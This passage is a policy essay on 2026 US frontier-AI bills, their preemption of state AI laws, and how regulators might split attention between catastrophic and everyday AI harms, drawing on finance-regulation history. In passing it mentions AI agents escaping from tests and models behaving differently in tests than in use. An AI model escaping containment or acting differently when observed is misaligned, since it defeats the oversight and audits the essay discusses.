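The Great American AI Act was the first serious proposal to combine federal rules for frontier AI with limits on state AI laws, as a trade. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept some preemption. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, and they released a draft on June 4.

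The draft offered a good deal on catastrophic risk. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the main duties:

- A developer with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a plan for measuring and limiting catastrophic risk, and must follow it.
- Developers must report a critical safety incident to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody could soon die or be seriously hurt.
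- The large developers must hire auditors licensed by CAISI, who check both that a company follows its plan and that the plan is good enough.
- Violations can cost up to $1 million a day.

The draft would give CAISI $100 million a year, ten times what Congress had allowed it for 2024. It would also address a few everyday harms by raising penalties for fraud committed with AI and requiring employers to say when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. It had no provisions on child safety.

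In return, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. According to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), states would keep generally applicable laws, such as a fraud statute that covers every business, and common-law remedies, such as suing for negligence. They would also keep laws on what happens when or after a company deploys a model. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

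The draft would clearly preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Its sponsors called this "federalizing" the laws, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) found no difference in the text between federalizing and preempting them. Some of the draft's replacement rules were weaker than the state rules. For example, New York and Illinois give companies 72 hours to report most incidents, while the draft gave them 15 days.

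The sponsors also expected the clause to reach beyond catastrophic risk. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists two more laws the clause would block, AB 2013 and part of SB 942. It criticizes AB 2013 for applying to startups and open-source developers as well as to the largest companies. SB 942 requires any AI company with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, sound and video its system makes. The draft would have replaced that duty with voluntary standards. A bill mostly about catastrophic risk would therefore have removed a legal protection for people trying to show that a video of them is fake.

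### A test for harm to children

How many other laws would be blocked depended on what "specifically regulating" means. For example, a state might forbid companies to offer a chatbot to children unless the underlying model has passed a pre-release test of whether it encourages self-harm.

On a narrow reading, the clause covers only laws much like SB 53. The state is regulating what companies may offer to children, and the draft expressly protected laws on the offering and use of AI. For this reason, DLA Piper expected laws on companion bots to survive.

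A court that read the draft broadly would look at what the state's law requires a company to do. The draft's definition of "development" included "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment," whether a model meets safety thresholds, which describes this test almost exactly. If the model failed, the developer would probably have to fine-tune it, which the definition also included. On this reading, the state's law would be void, even though its text is about children's chatbots.

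Bullock thinks courts would probably take something like the broad reading. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so he reasons from similar cases. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down part of a California ban on selling certain pork. The federal meat inspection law prevents states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court held that the sales ban in effect did that. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, any state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by writing it as a ban on sales.

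The table shows how the two readings would probably treat some state laws.

| State law | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must publish a plan for catastrophic risk | Blocked | Blocked |
| A chatbot for children needs a model that passed a test before release | Survives | Blocked |
| A chatbot must give suicidal users a crisis number | Survives | Probably survives, because a company can add this after release |
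| Employers must compare how their hiring software treats men and women | Survives | Probably survives, because it concerns use |
| Parents may sue for negligence after a child's death | Survives | Survives |

On the broad reading, states keep most of their power to respond to harm but lose much of their power to require that models be built to prevent it. That is a real loss for children, since a filter added after training may miss what better training would have stopped. The woman whom the screening program rejected is also affected, but less. Bullock believes the clause would almost certainly override Colorado's replacement law on automated decisions, some of California's privacy rules on the same subject, and Texas's ban on building AI to make child sexual abuse material. He is unsure about the many state laws on children's chatbots, such as Idaho's.

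Doubt about whether a law on catastrophic risk blocks state laws on everyday harms could discourage states from legislating before any court ruled. A company could challenge a state's testing law as soon as it passed, and the case might take three years, including appeals. Legislators who expected a long court case might drop the bill.

In the three-year scheduling case, starting with catastrophic risks would still be slightly better if a bar delayed the whole everyday regime by three years. Renewing the bar once would make the reverse order better, because the total for starting with catastrophic risks would rise to 184, against 164 for starting with everyday harms. On the narrow reading, the bar would cause hardly any delay. But the model includes preemption only as a delay, and a bar with the words "continue in effect" would also suspend laws that already protect people.

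### Who objected

Opposition to the draft was unusually broad. Labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it, and the House Democrats' AI commission rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Industry groups also objected, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get out of committee.

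The objections from AI safety groups are the most informative, because the draft gave these groups much of what they had asked for. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safety rules, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His organization warned in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* (2026) that the draft would freeze state laws protecting children, workers and consumers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but still opposed the draft, partly because states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

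These groups had their own reasons to side with people worried about everyday harms, since the ceiling would also have stopped states from passing stronger frontier laws. Bullock was less concerned about losing existing state laws, which he regards as a foundation for later work, than about losing those that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so he feared that the draft would lock in a 2026 framework that more capable models would soon make inadequate. He judged the draft worse than no law, even though he considered its frontier rules the best proposed in Congress and thinks the federal government urgently needs to build its capacity.

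His other objection was political. Child-safety laws have powerful supporters, and he saw no sense in asking them to give up those laws for a bill that did nothing for children. He suggested "one-to-one" preemption, in which a federal audit rule replaces only state audit rules. If the clause clearly worked that way, he expected most safety groups, and child-safety advocates too, to support the bill or at least stop opposing it.

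### The ceiling comes down

The sponsors largely took this advice. On July 23, seven weeks after the draft, they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The bill kept the safety plans, incident reports and auditors. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Suspensions would last 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one, with a hearing and a right to go to court, a procedure the June order against Fable 5 lacked.

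The new clause barred states from adding developer duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as matching preemption to what the bill itself does. The clause expressly preserved laws protecting minors, general laws, and rules on deployment and use, so the state's test for harm to children would survive whichever reading a court preferred.

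A state audit for hiring bias is a slightly harder case. The summary lists "third-party auditing" among the barred subjects, and a developer might argue that this covers every kind of audit. That argument looks weak because the summary also describes the clause as aimed at frontier safety laws. The bill could remove the doubt by specifying which audits the clause covers.

The bill also moved the boundary between the two categories of harm. It restored the single-incident requirement that the June draft had dropped. But it also added help with a "cyber weapon" to the kinds of assistance it covered, so it would probably cover the winter blackout even though people direct the attack.

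The reaction partly confirmed Bullock's prediction. He called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", and the safety group Encode said it was much better than the draft. Both comments come from *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, so they don't measure opinion as a whole. Even in that collection, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute asked Congress not to override state laws until their federal replacements were ready. The bill gave officials 180 days to write its main rules, and companies might have had weaker duties during that time if the state laws no longer applied. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers.

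After the summer's break-ins, the Senate began work on its own framework. On September 16, a coalition opposed to a ceiling wrote to Senate leaders. It included AI safety groups, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), is mainly about catastrophic risk. The groups ask for binding safety standards, compulsory independent audits and a federal floor that states can exceed. They mention chatbot rules for children only as a further measure that deserves attention. The groups evidently thought they could support a frontier law first, as long as it did not stop states from working on other harms.

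Three proposals were before Congress in early December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, the same day Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Hashim and colleagues compared the three and found that none would override stronger state laws. They called this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

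| Proposal | What it would do about frontier models | What it would do to state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nothing | Block most AI rules for ten years, later cut to five |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Require safety plans, incident reports and licensed auditors | Block laws "specifically regulating" model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Require much the same, and allow emergency suspensions | Block new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
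| FRONTIER Act, revised November 2026 | Rely on independent evaluators, without binding federal safety standards | Leave stronger laws in force |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Put government testers inside companies, set binding standards and make developers liable for some unintended harm | Leave stronger laws in force |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Require approval before release | Leave stronger laws in force |

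In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, a Republican, says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, so a floor has some support in both parties. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, and a floor would let state laws protect people until then.

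The proposals with the strictest frontier rules therefore require the states to give up the least authority. Rules on catastrophic risk did not need preemption to work. Obernolte wanted preemption before he had any frontier rules to offer, and Trahan accepted it to get his support. When the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause in July, the frontier rules survived and in some respects became stronger. The threat to everyday protections in June came from a bargaining choice, and later negotiations removed it.

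None of these bills has passed, and a floor may lose votes. Obernolte led the first two versions with Trahan but has not formally joined the revised one. Trahan says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to Hashim and colleagues. That should reduce the pressure to accept a ceiling, but President Trump could still veto a bill without one.

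If preemption returns, state laws on hiring or credit are more likely to be traded away than laws protecting children. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has described preemption as a give-and-take that must include exceptions for areas such as child safety and state procurement, according to Morgan Lewis' *Prepping for White House's Proposed AI Framework*. Both Trump's order and the July bill spared laws for children. Laws on hiring or credit have less support in these negotiations.

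## Can one government do both at once?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI as well as laws on everyday harms, so a legislature can evidently deal with both within a few years. The law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024) that governments never had to choose. They think that attention to one kind of AI risk mostly strengthens the case for regulating the other.

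Once a country has rules against present harms, legislators can amend them when a new danger appears, which is easier than writing a law from scratch. Fear of catastrophe also brings AI governance money, attention and the support of people who don't usually worry about discrimination or privacy. Some measures serve both purposes. In red teaming, for example, testers try to make a model misbehave, and in the same sessions they can find out whether it produces abusive text, how easily a user can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it gives away.

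Brauner and Chan (2023), who helped prepare that year's statement on extinction, add a technical reason in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They trace present and future harms to the same causes. Developers don't know how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and competition rewards companies that release systems without enough checks. For example, one American health program was supposed to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but it measured need by past spending. Less money had gone to Black patients, so the program discriminated against them. A far more capable system that pursued the wrong goal could do much greater damage.

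Still, harms with the same cause may need different remedies. Better ways of making models follow people's intentions would help with the health program and with escaped agents, but not with the winter blackout, where the model does exactly what the attackers ask.

Tokson and colleagues saw "little reason to think" that work on one category of risk would impede work on the other. The first draft of the Great American AI Act, two years later, was a reason to doubt this, because it would have suspended some state protections in exchange for frontier rules. Their argument is stronger on public support than on bargaining over a particular bill. If the two jobs don't interfere much, the gain from doing both at once is large. In the three-year scheduling case, building both regimes side by side works better than building one before the other, in either order, as long as it slows each by less than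 about 30%.

### Agreement without shared reasons

People who disagree about the size of catastrophic risk may still want the same law. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow a term from constitutional law, "incompletely theorized agreement", for cases where parties settle on a measure and leave aside their different reasons for wanting it. They recommend this when nobody is likely to resolve the underlying disagreement soon and a practical problem can't wait. They credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

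They suggest several subjects for AI, including military uses, disinformation and the publication of research that others could misuse. One person may want to curb disinformation to protect the next election, and another because they fear that a society unable to agree on facts would handle a catastrophe badly, but both can vote for the same bill. AI safety and consumer groups cooperated in much this way when they wrote jointly to Senate leaders in September 2026.

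Stix and Maas expect a united community to have more influence on policy, and they cite two historical cases. In 2003, a public quarrel between two scientists, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, reduced the debate on nanotechnology to a caricature. By contrast, the scientists who opposed missile defenses in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on a few concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These are selected examples, and the treaty also suited both superpowers, so unity among scientists can't be the whole explanation.

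An agreement of this kind can fail by being too vague to matter. A promise that developers will "ensure responsible AI development" commits nobody to anything, whereas a certification scheme with named safety tests does. An agreement may also fail by ending a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy.

Stix and Maas also warn that such agreements can be brittle. Suppose a labor union and an AI safety group together get a law passed that creates an AI inspectorate. When the inspectorate has to choose which ten cases to investigate first, the two groups again face the question they had put aside, whether catastrophic risks or everyday harms should come first.

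Researchers have done little to prepare for that moment. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences, and the safety papers from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

The AI ethics and AI safety literatures overlap a good deal. Both cover how to explain a model's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to, what happens when new data differ from the training data, and how to prevent misuse. But racial disparities, facial recognition and a person's ability to contest a decision come up almost only in the ethics papers, and catastrophic risk and hidden backdoors in models come up almost only in the safety papers.

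Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then had an AI model score how much each paper engaged with the other field and combined the concerns of both, and they checked 272 of the scored papers by hand. They classed 95.4% of all the papers as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 used ideas from both fields without examining the tensions between them, 59 tried to connect the fields' problems, and 32 mainly attacked the other side.

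The 95.4% figure is less worrying than it sounds, because a paper on bias in medical images has no particular reason to discuss loss of control. Specialists can also work separately and still help the same regulator. The difference in attention to public oversight matters more for governance. Among the papers that connected the fields, 13 of the 38 from AI safety discussed public oversight, including audits and incident reports, compared with only one of the 21 from AI ethics. The numbers are small, but they suggest that few people have worked out what a joint scheme would need.

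A safeguard against one harm can also worsen another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing a language model's toxic output biased the model against marginalized groups. A regulator that tested only for toxic output would have approved those methods.

### One measure, two designs

Incident reporting, outside audits and whistleblower protection could each help with both kinds of harm. If a government designed them for only one kind, they would probably work poorly for the other.

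**Incident reporting.** An office that collects reports of everyday harm mainly needs to count them. If it receives 40,000 reports a year, its staff could read a random 1% and estimate, to within about five percentage points, what share concern hiring. They would also need to know how many decisions the companies had made, because 200 complaints among 1,000 applicants are much more alarming than 200 among a million.

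Suppose ten of the 40,000 reports describe AI agents that escaped from a test. The 1% sample would miss all ten about 90% of the time. Rare dangers therefore need a separate channel, with deadlines in hours or days, a duty to report near misses and an engineer who reads every report. Officials can publish statistics on hiring complaints immediately, but they may have to keep a report about a software flaw secret until someone fixes the flaw.

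**Outside audits.** Thousands of employers may need an audit of their hiring software, so the method should be cheap and standard. An auditor of a frontier model has to rely on tests run before release. If the model behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be about one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 failures a day for a model that handles a million daily requests. Models can also behave differently in tests than in use, so the auditor has to examine the developer's security, its safeguards and how it decides to release a model.

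Brauner and Chan want independent auditors for both present and future dangers, and note that audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition. The same rule on who appoints auditors could serve both regimes, even if the auditors had little else in common.

Existing whistleblower laws may already protect a recruiter who reports a biased screening program, because discrimination is illegal. She mostly needs a simple way to report it and quick help if her employer fires her. An engineer who reports a dangerous model may have no violation to cite, so the law would have to protect reports based on a reasonable belief that a model is dangerous, even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

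The engineer's evidence may also contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, so the officials who receive it need secure systems and enough expertise to judge it. Anonymity also protects the engineer less, because a source is easy to identify if only eight people have seen a test result. A strong ban on retaliation therefore matters more.

A government can therefore use some legal protections, rules on independence and perhaps a single reporting website for both catastrophic risks and everyday harms. It will find it much harder to use the same staff to handle the reports.

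### Why an agency with two jobs may neglect one

Some American school reformers wanted to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this problem mathematically. In the model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, and the employer can measure some results better than others. A bonus for one task makes the worker try harder at it and give less attention to the rest.

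The case for a bonus on a measurable task weakens as the tasks competing with it become harder to measure, and sometimes a fixed wage is best. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other.

In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), law professor Eric Biber applied this work to government agencies. Congress rarely pays bonuses, but it can raise or cut an agency's budget and call its head to an unpleasant hearing. Biber predicted that agencies would do badly at goals that are hard to measure and conflict with more measurable ones, even if the staff worked hard and no industry had captured the agency. The US Forest Service, for example, has to produce timber, whose volume is easy to measure, and protect rare animals that are hard even to find. Some observers accuse it of favoring timber.

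A government's ability to do both jobs at once depends on whether they help or hinder each other. They help each other in Tokson and colleagues' example of red teaming, where one session can serve both purposes. But staff who spend an hour examining an employer's hiring records can't use that hour to examine a model's hacking skills.

An invented agency shows how strong the bias could be. It puts a share x of its staff on everyday harms and the rest, 1 − x, on rare risks. Results grow with the square root of the staff, so the first few people on a job achieve more than the last few. Everyone notices good work on everyday harms, but work on rare risks has only a chance p of being noticed, because a disaster that doesn't happen makes no news. The agency's expected credit is:

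√x + p√(1 − x)

The agency gains the most credit at x = 1/(1 + p²), where moving one more person in either direction would add nothing. With p = 1, it divides its staff evenly. With p = 0.25, about 94% of the staff work on everyday harms, even though nobody there thinks rare risks are unimportant.

A founding mission or a political alarm can reverse the bias. After the break-ins of 2026, a minister might ask about escaped agents every week and never mention hiring software. To allow for this, p can stand for the credit that work on rare risks earns relative to equally good work on everyday harms, so p can exceed 1. If the public values both kinds of work equally, the protection it gets is √x + √(1 − x), shown in the last column.

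| Relative credit for work on rare risks (p) | Staff on everyday harms | Staff on rare risks | Total protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 94% | 1.21 |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 1.34 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 1.34 |
| 0.25 | 94% | 6% | 1.21 |

At either end of the table, total protection is only about 14% lower than with an even split, but the neglected job achieves about two thirds less. People who depend on that job would have little reason to care that the total fell only slightly.

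Real officials also have consciences and professional pride. Congress can reserve staff for one purpose by law, but this works only if the staff are good and have time to do the work, which Congress can't easily check. Biber notes that agencies tend to hire people who believe in the main mission, so a bias from the agency's founding can outlast the alarm that caused it. One remedy is to make the neglected work easier to see. For example, an AI agency could publish how many dangerous flaws it found before release and how quickly developers fixed them.

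### Two failures in finance

Financial regulators have had two similar jobs for decades. They protect customers from unfair treatment, which happens often, and they try to keep banks solvent, because a large bank failure, though rare, can damage a whole economy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in the United States neglected the protection of borrowers, while those in Britain neglected the solvency of banks.

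In 1994 Congress gave the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, new powers over mortgages. According to Federal Reserve History's *Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994* (2024), some complaints behind the law concerned elderly homeowners who had borrowed for repairs such as a new roof. Borrowers reported very high interest rates, and some had not known they could lose their homes. The law banned certain risky terms on the most expensive loans and told the Fed to write further rules against unfair lending.

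Risky terms then became much more common, but the law didn't cover most of the loans because their interest rates were below its threshold. In December 2001 the Fed lowered the threshold and included the cost of one expensive kind of insurance in the calculation. Lenders largely stopped selling that insurance, but the law still covered few loans. The number peaked in 2005 at about 36,000, less than half of 1% of that year's refinancing and home improvement loans. Subprime mortgages, which go to riskier borrowers, made up about a fifth of new lending. The Fed did not adopt a rule meant to cover the entire subprime market until July 2008, after that market had shrunk.

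The FCIC, the official inquiry into the financial crisis, found that the Fed had not used its unique authority aggressively. HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable* reports that the inquiry called the lack of prudent mortgage standards a "pivotal failure". Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed until 2006, defended its record. He and his colleagues had doubted that anyone could enforce new rules on lenders that no agency regularly examined, and had feared cutting off credit to people who already struggled to borrow.

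This case doesn't fit the simplest version of the two-task model, because the harm was easy to see. Consumer groups kept bringing complaints to the Fed through its own advisory council. The Fed's founding mission explains the neglect better, since the Fed existed mainly to manage money and credit and to supervise banks. Greenspan's reasons may also have been sincere, in which case the Fed made a bad judgement rather than simply failing to pay attention. Either way, the neglect of everyday harm contributed to the rare disaster, because losses on bad mortgages helped start the crisis.

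Britain had given both jobs to one body, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). Royal Bank of Scotland failed in October 2008, and the government put in £45.5 billion to prevent its collapse. The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) found that only one of the 61 major topics the regulator's board discussed between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned the soundness of banks. The same was true of only one of the 110 items in the chief executive's reports to the board over that period.

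Supervisors spent much of their time on Treating Customers Fairly, a program prompted by earlier scandals over pensions and mortgages, just as the danger to banks was growing. The same team checked Royal Bank of Scotland's solvency and its treatment of customers, and it was about as small as the six-person team for HSBC, another giant bank. The FSA concluded that having both responsibilities had created a risk that attention would shift away from solvency in calm periods, much as the model predicts for a low p.

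But there were other causes. Regulators around the world believed that the financial system had become safer, and British politicians pressed the FSA for a "light touch". Specialists spent much of 2006 and 2007 working on solvency through Basel II, a new set of international capital rules, but this did nothing to make the bank more robust. A board that discussed solvency every month might have been just as complacent. When the government published these findings, it had already decided to break up the FSA, so its support for the new structure was hardly independent. The agenda counts are more convincing, but they measure attention, not what more attention would have achieved.

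### Separate regulators and their costs

Britain responded in 2013 by replacing the FSA with two regulators, an arrangement known as "twin peaks". The Prudential Regulation Authority oversees the soundness of financial firms, and the Financial Conduct Authority oversees their conduct. A supervisor of bank solvency can no longer neglect it in favor of customer complaints, because those are another body's responsibility. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission for the same reason.

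The evidence for splitting the two jobs between separate agencies is reasonable but mixed. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that US federal agencies with more programs performed worse. The main difficulty seems to come when an agency has to support and restrain the same people. An AI institute could easily end up in this position. If it relies on a developer's goodwill to test models before release, it will be reluctant to fine that developer over a chatbot that harmed a child.

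The study also warns that separating missions within an organization can cause coordination failures. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) concludes from a formal model that one agency with competing missions can do better than two when the tasks depend on each other. Biber says, for example, that it would be silly to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land, because they would have to negotiate over every project.

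The invented agency gives a rough idea of how much time two agencies could spend on coordination before a single agency would do better. Suppose Congress wants an even split and creates two equal agencies. If the single agency had worked with p = 0.25, the split is better unless coordination takes more than about 26% of everyone's time. With p = 0.5, the limit is only 10%. A mild bias may therefore not justify a second agency, particularly in a small country where the two would compete for the same few model testers.

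Separation can also leave no one responsible for a danger. Before 2008 Britain divided responsibility for the stability of the whole financial system among the FSA, the Bank of England and the Treasury. Mark Hoban, a Conservative minister, complained in *Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury* that in practice no one took responsibility. He was attacking a system Labour had set up, but the FSA also described its own role in financial stability as unclear. The Netherlands had already separated the two jobs under a twin peaks system before the crisis, and its government still had to rescue large banks.

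In AI, a children's chatbot built on a frontier model could fall into such a gap. The model testers might consider it a consumer matter, while the consumer agency assumes the testers have checked the model. A law could put one agency in charge of such cases and require the other to answer its questions by a fixed date.

Biber describes a middle option in which a second agency monitors the first. If the second agency can only comment on decisions, the arrangement takes few resources, but the comments are easy to ignore. If it can block decisions, the arrangement works better but leads to delay and lawsuits. The European Union has chosen something close to the comment-only version by letting national regulators ask its AI Office to act.

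The United States partly separated the two jobs in finance after the 2008 crisis. In 2010 Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and gave it the Fed's power to write mortgage rules, along with consumer protection powers from other agencies. The bureau issued a new rule under the 1994 law in 2013. It had unusual protection from political pressure because its money came from the Fed rather than from yearly votes in Congress.

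That protection proved limited. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, ordered its staff to stop most of their work. In April the administration tried to dismiss about 1,500 of the bureau's roughly 1,700 employees, but a federal judge blocked the dismissals while a lawsuit continued. In July Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding by nearly half. Consumer protection had been slow and easy to neglect as one of the Fed's many jobs. Giving it to a separate agency sped it up, but also made it easier for a hostile administration to attack it without affecting the supervision of banks.
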